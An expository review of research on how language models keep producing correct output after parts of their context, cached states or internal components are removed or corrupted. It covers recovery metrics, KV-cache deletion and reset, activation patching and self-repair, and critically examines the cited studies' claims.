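# How language models recover from disrupted context, and what this shows about reliance on their own outputs

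## Context, disruption and recovery: the basic concepts

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token becomes part of the context the model uses to produce the next. Sometimes the model continues correctly even when part of that context is missing or damaged. Researchers have produced such cases by deleting words from a question, removing an image halfway through an answer, erasing stored internal states, and inserting false steps into a model's reasoning.

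Researchers study these cases partly for practical reasons. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, list scanning errors, faulty speech transcripts, failed tool calls and copy-paste noise among the ways real inputs go wrong. Researchers also draw inferences from these cases about how models work. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, removed an image midway through a model's reasoning and saw accuracy fall only slightly. They concluded that the model was completing its reasoning mainly from its own output. That may be right, but the small loss alone doesn't establish it, because a model can produce a correct continuation in several ways, some of which have little to do with its own text.

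### How a model generates text

At each step the model takes its whole context, meaning the prompt, any image and the text generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual notation for this next-token distribution is

`p(x_t | prompt, x_1 ... x_(t-1))`

where x_t is the token at step t and x_1 ... x_(t-1) are the tokens already written. An image, where there is one, counts here as part of the prompt. A sampling rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one; other rules draw at random, so that a token with a probability of 10% comes up about one time in ten. The chosen token joins the context, and the same computation runs again for the next position. This loop is autoregressive generation.

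Suppose the prompt reads "A train covers 120 km in 2 hours. Its speed in km/h is", and the model assigns 90% probability to "60" and 2% to "240". It will sample "240" in about one run out of fifty, and every later token in those runs will depend on both the prompt and "240". The model cannot take the token back and can only write more text, which may correct the mistake or build on it.

Tokens that the model itself has sampled earlier in the same response or conversation are its self-generated text. In the formula they stand to the right of the bar, next to the prompt, and the model processes them with the same machinery. Experimenters exploit this: they can write text into the model's turn, and the model continues from it as it would from any other context. Text of this sort goes by the name of prefill. It is how von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions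 on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, planted errors in reasoning that a model had written and then had the same model carry on. (Confusingly, "prefilling" also has a technical meaning, which *InfoFlow KV* (2026) uses: the phase in which a model processes its input before generating anything. The two have only the name in common.)

Much of the self-generated text discussed here is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. When a model writes "speed = 120 / 2", it adds to its context a partial result that later steps can use. A chain of thought can put thousands of tokens between the question and the answer.

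### Stored states, and two ways of losing an input

Inside the model every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a list of numbers. These internal numerical states are the model's activations. Attention is the operation by which one token's activations take in information from those of earlier tokens. For each token a layer computes three further lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k_i of every token so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and sums the values v_i in proportion:

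`weight_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)`

`output = Σ_i weight_i · v_i`

Here d is the number of entries in a key. A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same when new text is added after it. Models therefore store them in a key-value cache. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes how each step computes a query, key and value for the new token only, and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. Without the cache, as *BaKlaVa* (2025) points out, the model would recompute the keys and values of all preceding tokens at every step.

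To add an image to the same sequence, an encoder cuts it into patches and converts each patch into a visual token, a unit that the language model can process together with text. One image can yield hundreds or thousands of visual tokens. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, divide the attention of each newly generated token into three shares, for the image, the text of the prompt and the self-generated text. These shares add up to one, so deleting the image's stored states raises the other two. In an invented example, attention in one layer at a given step puts 30% of its weight on the image, 20% on the prompt and 50% on self-generated text. After the image's states are deleted, attention renormalises over the remaining states, as *MomentKV* (2026) explains, so the prompt receives 20/70, or 29%, and the self-generated text 50/70,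 or 71%. The share for self-generated text has risen by 21 points although neither the query nor the remaining keys have changed. A high share after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the model relies more on its own text.

An experimenter who wants to take the image away in mid-answer has a choice of method. Cache deletion discards the stored states of some tokens and keeps those of the others as the model first computed them. Cache reset discards all stored states and recomputes them from the text that remains. Anyone reading the transcript would see the same words in both cases, but the states behind the words differ. For a context in which the image comes first, then the question, then the answer so far:

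| | Image | States of the question | States of the answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | present | computed with the image visible | computed with the image visible |
| After cache deletion | gone | computed with the image visible | computed with the image visible |
| After cache reset | gone | recomputed without the image | recomputed without the image |

Under deletion, the model computed every surviving state in the table while the lost input was still visible. The keys and values for the word "triangle" in a half-written answer may therefore contain information from the drawing that no word of the answer expresses. After a reset, the model has only the words. Sammani and Deligiannis used deletion and Sun and colleagues used a reset, so their results bear on different questions, even though both teams found that models continue fairly well when the image is removed late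 enough.

The same holds for text. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, divide an edited context into a prefix, a deleted span and a retained suffix. The prefix's states remain valid because they do not depend on later tokens. The suffix's states do not remain valid, because the model computed them with the deleted span in context; *KVEraser* (2026) calls them contaminated. Deletion also leaves a gap in the position numbers. Yu and colleagues close the gap by shifting the suffix to earlier positions, while Sammani and Deligiannis keep the old numbers. Both procedures leave the content of the suffix's states unchanged.

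*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information such leftover states contain, using three models and 600 short histories in which a later record overrides an earlier one. In the paper's example, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics. An update then names Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar, as the creator. The experimenters made the old creator record inaccessible and asked who employs the creator according to the earlier records. When they removed the record's cache entries but kept the later states, the models answered between 74.0% and 82.2% of such questions correctly. When they recomputed the later states without the record, accuracy fell to between 32.7% and 60.3%. Positions had little effect, since closing the gap left by the removed entries changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

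For questions about the current creator, the leftover information interfered, and recomputing raised the accuracy of two of the three models. So the surviving states help if the loss was an accident but can do harm if the deletion was a deliberate edit.

### Kinds of disruption

A disruption is any removal or corruption of part of the context or of the internal states computed from it. It can hit five things, and each of them can either vanish or go wrong:

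| What it hits | Removal | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | a word drops out | a misspelling, a wrong word, an irrelevant sentence |
| Image | the image disappears from the context | another image takes its place |
| Self-generated text | earlier steps disappear | a false step appears among the true ones |
| Stored states | cache entries disappear | altered entries take their place |
| Activations | part of a layer's output drops to zero | noise enters the layer's output |

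Corruption can mislead a model in a way that removal cannot. If a number is missing from a word problem, the model has to infer it or go without, but a wrong number can lead it to a coherent solution to a different problem. The line between removal and corruption is not always sharp, however. Garg and Beck damaged prompts by deleting words, replacing them with function words, shuffling their letters and interleaving irrelevant sentences. The last of these belongs with corruption because it keeps every original word but mixes in foreign material.

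The timing of the disruption matters at least as much. If the disruption comes before generation begins, the model computes every state and token from the damaged input, so the missing content has to come from the undamaged part of the prompt or from what the model learned in training. If it comes during generation, the model has already computed states and generated text from the intact input, and either may preserve what the input contained. Reliance on text the model generated earlier can therefore explain how lost content survived only when the disruption comes during generation.

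A model can recover from damage to its context only if the correct answer is the same before and after the damage. If the damage deletes "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?", a scorer would mark a faithful answer to the damaged question as wrong. Garg and Beck guard against this by leaving the answer choices untouched and, in reading tasks, the phrase in the passage that contains the answer. When an edit is deliberate, the model should instead answer from the edited context. In one test by Yu and colleagues, a long context contains two facts under the same key, and deleting one of them changes the list of values that the model should give. A model that still gave the old list would fail the task, even though it had preserved the deleted information.

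### What counts as recovery

Recovery means reaching a correct continuation after a disruption that could have prevented it. Nobody can observe in a single case what the disruption could have prevented, so researchers often use a looser definition. Garg and Beck call an instance "repaired" when the corrupted input produces the correct answer, but they warn that matching outputs do not show whether the model preserved the underlying computation. At least four other things can be mistaken for recovery.

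The model may never have needed the damaged part. If a geometry problem states the lengths of all three sides in its text and the drawing only repeats them, the model can lose the drawing without losing any information. What the model needs also depends on the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image*, used a memory-saving method that deletes cache entries as a model reasons. By the end of a round of reasoning about a chart, it had deleted 97.9% of the chart's entries. Accuracy on a follow-up question about the same chart was then 24.3 points lower than with a full cache, compared with 8.3 points lower when the same question came first. A test with only one question may therefore make a loss look harmless, because the lost information can be useless for that question but necessary for the next.

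A model may also guess the answer from general knowledge. If the passage that gives Canberra as the capital of Australia is removed, the model will very likely still answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital. Sun and colleagues met this problem with MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images. Their model answered 30.9% of the questions correctly from the text alone, so they excluded these from the experiment. Some of the answers may have been guesses, and others may have come from questions whose wording contained everything necessary. The check does not distinguish between the two, but setting a baseline does not require it.

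Fluent continuation is easier to distinguish from recovery, provided someone checks the answer. For example, a photograph of seven boats might disappear when a model is halfway through describing it. If the model continues in good prose, without any visible break, but counts five boats, it has not recovered.

Finally, the model may have settled the answer before the disruption. For example, the image might be removed just after the chain of thought reads "so the angle is 40 degrees, let me write this up", when the model only has to copy the answer. One check is to stop the model at the point of disruption and ask for its answer immediately. If that answer is already right, the rest of the response provides little evidence about recovery. A wrong answer is somewhat weaker evidence that the model had not settled the answer, since the activations might already determine an answer that the model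 would not yet give when asked.

### Measuring recovery

Because models can often answer without the input, a raw accuracy figure after a disruption is hard to interpret. It needs a baseline, the no-input floor: the accuracy a model reaches when it never received the relevant input, through guessing or general knowledge. With A for accuracy, the share of the input's benefit that survives the disruption is

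`R = (A_disrupted - A_floor) / (A_clean - A_floor)`

In another invented example, a model scores 70% on the intact task, 60% after the disruption and 40% when it never sees the input. The input is therefore worth 30 points, of which 20 remain after the disruption, so R is 20/30, or 67%. The plain ratio of 60 to 70 is higher, at 86%, because it also counts the 40 points the model would have scored with no input.

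Zhou and colleagues do not report R, but readers can calculate it from their counts on the historical questions. The clean condition is full access to the old records, the disruption is cache deletion, and the floor is the accuracy after the later states are recomputed with the records hidden.

| Model | Clean | After cache deletion | Floor | Plain ratio | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 84% | 74% |
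| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 81.3% | 60.3% | 95% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.2% | 44.8% | 85% | 72% |

The floors are high because the name that answers the question remained elsewhere in the text in 520 of the 600 cases. The plain ratio includes the floor in the performance kept, so for all three models it overstates how much performance remained after the deletion.

R is 1 when the disruption does not lower accuracy and 0 when the model does no better than if it had never had the input. It can fall below zero, since a misleading input may be worse than none. R is unstable when the clean accuracy and the floor are close. For example, with a clean score of 45% and a floor of 42%, a one-point change in the disrupted score moves R by about 0.33. R also counts answers the model had already settled on before the disruption as fully recovered.

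R also hardly applies to some disruptions. When someone deletes part of a prompt before generation, the model never receives that part. If the floor is measured by removing the same part, R = 0 by construction, so the floor has to come from removing more, such as the entire passage. When the disruption damages the model's reasoning but leaves the question intact, a model without the earlier reasoning could still solve the problem from the start. The floor is then close to the clean score, so the denominator of R, the difference between the two, is close to zero.

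Selecting the questions can serve part of the same purpose. Sun and colleagues lowered the floor towards zero by excluding questions their model could answer from text alone. At the other end, von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models had solved, so that a later failure would suggest that the intervention had caused it. To limit lucky guesses, they also allowed at most 20 problems for any one answer, because the 20 most common answers made up 52.78% of all answers in their mathematics set. Results from questions selected in these ways may not carry over to harder or more ambiguous ones.

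Other measures compare outputs in more detail. Exact match requires the expected answer word for word, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words (it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over tokens). Token agreement compares the disrupted run with the clean run instead of the correct answer. Garg and Beck record whether both prompts lead to the same sequence of output tokens. Under this measure, a correct answer counts as a failure if its wording differs from the clean run's, and a mistake that both runs share counts as agreement.

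When sampling is random, a single continuation may succeed or fail by luck. Von Recum and colleagues therefore sampled eight continuations after each intervention and recorded whether at least one, a majority (five or more) or all eight reached the correct answer. The choice of threshold strongly affects the measured success rate. If each continuation had an independent 70% chance of being right, at least one would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, a majority about 81% of the time, and all eight about 6% of the time. The team relied mainly on the majority figure because it was the least affected by chance errors in sampling.

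The last common measure is added length, which is how many more tokens a model writes after the disruption than in the undisturbed run. Accuracy alone does not measure this. Von Recum and colleagues subtract the text they inserted before they compare lengths. Sammani and Deligiannis count no saving from a deletion if the response grew longer than the original, because the model may have generated extra reasoning to make up for the missing image. A longer response does not guarantee success, however. When Sammani and Deligiannis removed the visual tokens from the last 15 layers of one model, its average response on a test of visual illusions grew from 109 tokens to 268, and its score fell from 74.55 to 68.03.

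## Recovery when the prompt is damaged before generation begins

Suppose a model has to continue the sequence 2, 4, _, 8, 10. The gap hardly matters because the remaining numbers are redundant, and the model can get the step between terms from any of several pairs. The last two numbers differ by 2, so the next number is 10 + 2 = 12. The first two numbers give the same step, and so do the numbers on either side of the gap, since (8 − 4) / 2 = 2. The model could also work out the missing 6, but it doesn't need to.

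If a wrong number fills the gap, as in 2, 4, 0, 8, 10, the differences between neighbours are 2, −4, 8 and 2, and a solver has to disregard the middle two. The correct difference, 2, still appears twice and each wrong one only once, so even simply adding the most common difference to the last number would give 12.

Garg and Beck tested how well language models cope with damage of this kind, first on number sequences and then on questions in English.

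### Number sequences

The experimenters trained two small attention-only transformers from scratch for the number task, one with 4 layers and one with 10. Unlike ordinary language models, these have no MLPs, the blocks that process each position separately. The training sequences contained no errors. Each sequence rose by a constant step, fell by a constant step, alternated between adding and subtracting, or rose by a step that grew by one each time. Each number had its own token, and the experimenters shuffled the token numbering, so the models had to learn the order of the numbers from the sequences.

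The test sequences had 40 to 140 numbers. The experimenters replaced between 10% and 90% of these with zeros, with wrong values from inside the sequence's range, or with wrong values from outside it. They always left the last number intact. With 10% of the numbers replaced by zeros, the 10-layer model gave the right next number 94.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.0% with 30% replaced and to 22.6% with 50% replaced.

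Missing information does not explain that decline, because the prompt still contained ample evidence for the answer, which the model mostly failed to use. In a sequence of 40 numbers with a constant step, half of them zeroed, a pair of neighbours survives only if both numbers do, which has a probability of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last pair survives with a probability of 0.5 because its final number is never zeroed. About 38 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 10 pairs should therefore stay intact, and each of them gives the right step.

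Garg and Beck also finetuned the 10-layer model on sequences with some numbers replaced by zeros, using the clean sequences as the target. Before finetuning, accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After finetuning on sequences with half their numbers zeroed, it fell to 50% only when 90% were corrupted, and accuracy on clean sequences dropped only from 99.9% to 99.7%. Heavier corruption during finetuning reduced clean accuracy more, to 92.2% at a rate of 70% and to 60.0% at 90%.

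Garg and Beck call the original ability spontaneous because the models' training included no damaged input. The term needs slight qualification because they trained both models with dropout, a standard technique that sets a random share of internal values (here 10%) to zero at each training step. The models were therefore trained to handle missing internal values, though never wrong numbers. A comparison model without dropout would show how much dropout contributed to the ability.

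### Questions in English

The five pretrained models, ranging from Gemma-3-1B to Qwen3-32B, answered multiple-choice questions on science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (CommonsenseQA), and questions about a short passage that contains the answer. In one science question, George wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and the model has to choose the skin surface that will produce the most heat. With half the text replaced by function words, the question begins "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them". The four choices are still there: dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil, and palms covered with lotion. A reader who knows about friction can probably answer from "warm", "rubbing" and the choices.

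Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting or replacing words did the most harm, misspellings did less, and irrelevant sentences did least. Accuracy fell most on the passage questions. This may be because models rely heavily on general knowledge for the other questions, and it is of little help with the details of one particular passage.

Guessing also contributes, and the answer choices alone may hint at the correct one. Garg and Beck included a corruption rate of 100%, which comes close to the no-input floor that the measure R requires, but they don't subtract any floor when they count repaired answers. They acknowledge that knowledge from pretraining may contribute, and they reserve the term "spontaneous context restoration" for the small models.

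In these experiments, the prompt was damaged before the models had written anything. In the number task, the scored output is a single token directly after the prompt. In the question tasks, the prompt asks for only the answer, so no chain of thought comes between the damage and the answer. Models can therefore recover when they have no text of their own to rely on, and **recovery alone does not show that a model relies on its own earlier text**.

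### Where damage matters inside the network

Garg and Beck used activation patching to trace the damage through the layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method as running a model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then copying an internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run. The remaining layers compute as usual. If the output changes, the damage to that state was affecting the output.

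In the example above, one would store the activations for 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and then run the model on 2, 4, 0, 8, 10. At a chosen layer one would overwrite the activations at the position of the 0, or at the position of the final 10, where the model makes its prediction. The measure is the change in the correct token's logit, which is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities:

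`effect = | logit(corrupted run, with clean state patched in) − logit(corrupted run) |`

In the first layer of the 10-layer model (layer 0), patching a corrupted position changed the logit about 20 times as much as patching a clean one. By layers 3 and 4, clean positions had the larger effect and corrupted positions had almost none. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from patching the prediction position, which had 17 times the effect of other clean positions. The pretrained models showed the same sequence, though the depth of the crossover varied by task. In these models, the experimenters could patch only prompts corrupted by replacement or misspelling, because deletions and insertions misalign the positions. Garg and Beck describe this sequence as a two-phase repair process.

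Calling this pattern "repair" goes beyond the patching evidence. Both ends of the pattern follow from the architecture. After a single layer, the clean positions have had only one round of attention to take in information from the corrupted ones, so their states have changed little and patching them has little effect. After the last layer, the model computes the next token from the state at the prediction position alone, so patching any other position has no effect. The influence of the damage has to move from the corrupted positions to the prediction position whether or not the model repairs anything. The informative parts of the result are how early this happens and how much of the influence passes through other clean positions on the way, because the architecture does not determine either.

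The effects are also hard to read as repair because a large effect marks a position where the corrupted run still differs from the clean run in a way that matters to the output. If the network had fully restored the clean state there, patching in the clean state would change nothing and the effect would be zero. A run that ends in a wrong answer would probably show the same movement across positions. The main measure also takes absolute values, so it does not distinguish patches that lower the correct token's logit from patches that raise it.

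Patching can also place corrupted states in a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that this tests what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while placing clean states in a corrupted run tests what is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results, for example when an output needs two components at once. Corrupting either component breaks the output, but restoring only one does not recover it. The two-phase result comes from restoring clean states, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against inferring from that kind of evidence that a component is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, since other pathways may be just as sufficient.

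Garg and Beck also ablated parts of the 10-layer model, meaning they disabled them to see what would change. Each layer has eight attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. Garg and Beck made up to eight heads in a single layer attend equally to every earlier position. With 30% of the numbers zeroed, accuracy was 65.0% when all eight heads were altered, averaged over the choice of layer, compared with 67.0% for the intact model. They conclude that repair does not depend on the heads of any single layer. That is reasonable for their model, but the ablation also did not locate a component that does the repair.

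### What separates success from failure

A more direct approach is to compare the damaged run's states with the clean run's. Garg and Beck did so with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular:

`cos = (h_clean · h_corrupted) / (|h_clean| |h_corrupted|)`

In the 10-layer model, the similarity at the prediction position stayed at about 0.95 when the answer was right but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when the answer was wrong.

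The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, measures how well such a score predicts the outcome. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect predictor has 1. Among sequences with the same corruption rate, cosine similarity reached 0.80 to 0.95 in the small models. A high value is largely expected at the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that state, and a state near the clean one will usually yield the clean answer. The values for earlier layers are therefore more informative.

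In the pretrained models, cosine similarity often failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. A linear probe, here a logistic regression that learns a weight for every number in the state, did better. It also doesn't need the clean prompt, which nobody has in practice. The probe predicted failure with a mean AUC of 0.78 from the state after the first layer at the end of the damaged prompt, before the model had written anything. Flagging the 10% of inputs the probe rated riskiest would catch between 16.4% and 33.4% of all failures, depending on the test condition, compared with 10% for random flagging.

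Some of that 0.78 may reflect how badly each prompt was damaged, because the figure pools prompts with different corruption rates and heavily damaged prompts fail more often. Garg and Beck note this confound, and they evaluated cosine similarity at fixed corruption rates to avoid it. A probe that detects the amount of damage, or the difficulty of the question, can still provide a useful warning, but it does not reveal a repair process.

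The last comparison concerns curvature. Let e be the difference between the corrupted and the clean state at the prediction position, and let g be the function by which the later layers turn that state into a logit. The experimenters added a fraction α of e to the clean state and compared the real change in the logit with a straight-line forecast based on the slope of g at the clean state:

`gap(α) = | g(h_clean + α·e) − g(h_clean) − α·∇g·e | ≈ ½ α² |eᵀHe|`

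H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes, and the approximation on the right holds for small α. A quarter of the way to the corrupted state (α = 0.25), the forecast was close for both successes and failures. At α = 1, the forecast error in the small models was up to six to eight times as large for failures as for successes. In the pretrained models, this ratio grew from about 2 at α = 0.25 to about 4 at α = 1.

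Garg and Beck conclude that failed examples move into more sharply curved regions rather than just moving further. They argue that a difference in distance would keep the ratio of the failed examples' gap to the successful examples' gap constant, while curvature makes it grow. This argument does not work. A difference in curvature can also leave the ratio constant, because the α² cancels if both gaps are proportional to it. And a difference in distance can make the ratio grow, even if the curve is the same for every example. Suppose the gap after a move of size s is s² + s⁴, and failures move 1.5 times as far as successes. The ratio then rises from 2.4 at α = 0.25 to 3.7 at α = 1.

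The finetuning experiment supports the curvature account somewhat better. Finetuning on moderate damage reduced the gap even after correcting for the size of the move. The reduction was largest at around 50% corruption, which also gave the best robustness, but this is still a correlation. Finetuning Llama-3-8B on damaged questions also generally made it more robust, most clearly on the passage questions, although no single corruption rate was best for every task.

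None of this settles whether the models actively repair damaged prompts, which would require a process that responds to the damage itself. On the science questions, a probe on first-layer states could tell damaged prompts from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.95 in every pretrained model, so the information such a process would need is available. But later layers may not use everything a probe can extract. One could test this by removing the information from the activations and seeing whether recovery suffers. Until someone does, the simpler reading is that the models apply their ordinary computation to a damaged prompt, and that it succeeds when enough of the prompt or of their general knowledge points to the right answer.

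### Compensation after damage inside the network

The term "self-repair" comes from experiments that disable part of the network but leave the prompt intact. Another component can then recompute from the prompt what the disabled one would have supplied. When the prompt has lost a word, no component can read that word, so evidence of self-repair does not explain recovery from a damaged prompt. Both cases still raise the question of whether an active process produces the recovery.

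*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. A later attention layer often raised its contribution to the correct token, and late MLPs that normally lower that token's logit lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers described the computations as actively self-repairing. The model had never trained with dropout, so this kind of compensation doesn't require practice with missing parts.

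In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct logit with how much that logit fell when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. This compensation occurred in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

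Part of the recovery came from routine scaling. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the sum of all components' outputs by a measure of that sum's size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. This scaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda regard that figure as a rough guide. They also found neurons that cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. They had at first assumed that models repair themselves intentionally, but came to suspect that much of the effect is a by-product.

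Newer work develops that suspicion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements true or false, and in each of them they identified one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from +1 (intact) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (the signal of the opposite statement). Over this range, the contribution E of a later unit to the verdict followed a nearly straight line:

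`E(λ) = own + γ·λ`

A unit with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 when the signal is intact, which works against the verdict. It contributes +1 at λ = 0 and +3 at λ = −1. If an experimenter compared only the intact and ablated models, the unit would seem to compensate for the damage, although its response to the signal never changed. The contribution of a unit that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise. Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that units already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that self-repair is the release of this opposition. They tested this on one task with a one-word answer and on a known circuit in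 GPT-2 Small, so it may not cover every case.

Some components seem idle until others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time in the intact GPT-2 Small hardly distinguished eight known backup heads from other heads (AUC 0.60), but measuring how much more each head mattered after the primary heads were removed distinguished them clearly (AUC 0.94). This also affects how to interpret Garg and Beck's ablation, because a part of the network can look dispensable when other parts can do its job. But a head can matter more after an ablation without having detected any damage. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may respond to the same signal that a task remains to be done, and that the earliest head normally removes the signal by doing the task.

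How much of the loss a network makes up also depends on the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences in which two people go to a shop, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the outcome exactly:

`loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation`

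Suppression here comes from heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. When the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the network recovered 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, and the net backup response of the other components for 0.51. Gupta and colleagues then removed a contribution of 0.5 logits from each of six Pythia models trained on the same data. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than was removed, while the largest, with 12 billion, remained 0.38 logits short. The largest model normally applies much less suppression, so it can recover less by reducing it.

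After a somewhat larger ablation, the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.58 logits. The loss rose to 0.88 when the experimenters held selected backup heads at their outputs from the undamaged run. These heads therefore do protect the answer by changing their output, whether or not any part of the network detects the damage.

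## Continuing after an image has been removed

When an image is removed partway through an answer, the model has already had a chance to process it, unlike when the prompt is damaged from the start. This makes mid-answer removal a more direct test of whether a model can work from its own text, although a good result could still have several explanations.

### Finishing from the written text

Sun and colleagues tested QVQ-72B-Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team that writes long chains of thought about images. They let the model reason normally and divided each chain into eight intervals by token count. They then gave the first k intervals back to the model as a prompt, with k from 0 to 7, reset the cache and let it finish without the image. After excluding questions the model could answer from text alone, they found that accuracy was 43.1% in normal runs and 40.9%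 when the image was removed at the halfway point. Removing the image early could lower accuracy by about 20 points.

They describe the loss as shrinking exponentially with the position of the cut:

`loss(k) ∝ e^(-k)`

The formula can't be literally true. A loss of 2.2 points at k = 4 would imply a loss of 2.2 × e⁴, or about 120 points, at k = 0, but the model has only 43.1 points to lose. The loss does shrink as the cut moves later, but more slowly than the formula implies.

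The 20-point loss is also smaller than one might expect. If the exclusion had brought the no-input floor to zero, removing the image before any reasoning would eliminate nearly all of the 43.1 points. Either the model had already read a good deal from the image by the early cuts, or some questions were still guessable. The second explanation is quite possible if the model guesses differently on each attempt. A random guess on a four-option question fails three times out of four, so most guessable questions would remain after the exclusion, and a fresh guess would get a quarter of them right.

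The main result holds with either floor. With a floor of zero, R, the share of the image's benefit that remains after the image is removed at the halfway point, is 40.9/43.1, or 95%. With a floor of 23.1%, which is 20 points below normal accuracy, R is 17.8/20, or 89%.

It is unclear how much work the model still had to do at the halfway point. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, stopped three other image-reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On two of the four tests, it ended more than 2 points below its peak. If QVQ behaves similarly, it had already reached many of its answers by the halfway point, and the second half of the chain needed neither the image nor much further reasoning. Asking QVQ for its answer at each cut would show how many answers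 it had reached by then.

### Deleting only the image's stored states

Sammani and Deligiannis left the text's states alone and deleted the image's from the cache after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. They tested eight models with between 2 and 38 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. The scores of Qwen3-VL-32B show how much the effect depends on the task:

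| Test | Intact | After 50 tokens | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista (logic puzzles with images) | 51.56 | 27.90 | 35.49 | 45.98 | 47.54 |
| WeMath (visual mathematics) | 74.31 | 67.64 | 70.29 | 73.62 | 73.91 |
| MMStar (mixed perception and reasoning) | 62.33 | 56.87 | 60.80 | 61.13 | 61.80 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading images) | 75.71 | 74.24 | 75.50 | 75.60 | 75.60 |

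On LogicVista, the model lost almost half its score when the image was removed after 50 tokens, and it still lost 5.58 points when the image stayed until token 200. On HallusionBench, the earliest removal lowered the score by only 1.47 points.

Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the models depend little on the image after about 200 tokens. But removing the image at token 200 can't affect a response that ended at token 120. Decoding was greedy, so that response is identical to the original and brings the average loss closer to zero.

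Their data allow a rough check. For each condition they report the average percentage of prompt tokens that the deletion removed, and they count zero for any response that had already ended or that grew longer than the original. An affected response contributes less than 100% to this average, because the text of the prompt stays. The average is therefore a lower bound on the share of responses that the deletion reached. Dividing the overall loss by this bound gives the largest net loss that those responses can have suffered. For Qwen3-VL-32B:

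| Test | Deleted after | Overall loss | Responses reached | Net loss among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 50 tokens | 23.66 | at least 41.9% | at most 56.5 |
| LogicVista | 100 tokens | 16.07 | at least 40.3% | at most 39.9 |
| LogicVista | 200 tokens | 5.58 | at least 37.5% | at most 14.9 |
| LogicVista | 300 tokens | 4.02 | at least 28.2% | at most 14.3 |
| HallusionBench | 50 tokens | 1.47 | at least 53.1% | at most 2.8 |
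| HallusionBench | 100 tokens | 0.21 | at least 44.4% | at most 0.5 |
| HallusionBench | 200 tokens | 0.11 | at least 4.6% | at most 2.4 |
| HallusionBench | 300 tokens | 0.11 | at least 1.3% | at most 8.5 |

The small losses on HallusionBench at 50 and 100 tokens are evidence of robustness, because about half of the responses or more were still being generated when the image was deleted. The figures for 200 and 300 tokens are much weaker evidence. In the extreme case of InternVL-3.5-8B, the average reduction was 0.00% at both points and the score was the same as without deletion, most likely because all the responses had already ended.

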